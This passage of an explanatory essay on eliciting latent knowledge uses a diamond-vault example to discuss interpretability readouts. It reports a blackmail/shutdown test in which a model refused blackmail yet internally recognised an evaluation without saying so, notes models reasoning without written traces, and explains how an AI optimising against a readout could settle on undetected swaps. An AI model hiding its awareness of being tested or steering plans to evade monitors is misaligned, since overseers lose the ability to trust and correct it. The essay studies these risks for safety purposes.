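The reporting problem arises even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive. The owner might train the AI to answer "Is the diamond safe?" using examples labelled by people. The AI could learn to answer from its world model, or to predict what a person would conclude from the images. Both methods give the same answers on ordinary examples, so they earn the same reward. They differ only when the images are misleading, which is when the owner most needs an accurate answer.

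There is already some evidence that models have information that does not appear in their written output. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a tool that Anthropic used to turn the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.6 into text. In one test, the model found out that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had material it could use to blackmail him. It refused to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test. But the tool's descriptions of its internal activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time. In most of those 10, the model's written output hardly ever mentioned this.

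One part of the tool puts a pattern of the model's activity into words, and another tries to rebuild the pattern from that description. Training rewards both parts for an accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that every statement in the description is true. The descriptions are therefore not direct readings of what the model knows.

Better access to a model's internal states is becoming more important because its written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to doing work that can help with safety sooner. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does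 not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Tools for reading out the concepts a model is using partway through a calculation are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of one such method. The older version averaged over many places in the text, some of which added a lot of noise. The new one groups similar patterns of activity, largely discards the groups that give poor results, and recovers the steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. However, if such a tool returned the word "diamond", the owner would still not know which diamond the AI was representing. The tool would also have to show whether the AI connected the stone on the pedestal with the one from the anchor date.

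Using the readout to choose plans creates a further problem. Suppose the readout detects 99% of planned swaps, and the AI considers 1,000 ways to make one. About ten will go undetected. If the AI scores higher for making a swap as long as the readout doesn't flag it, its search will tend to settle on one of those ten. An owner could reduce this pressure by excluding the readout from the score and using it only to decide which plans a person should examine before the AI acts. But the AI would still have a reason to defeat the check if it could predict which plans the person would stop.
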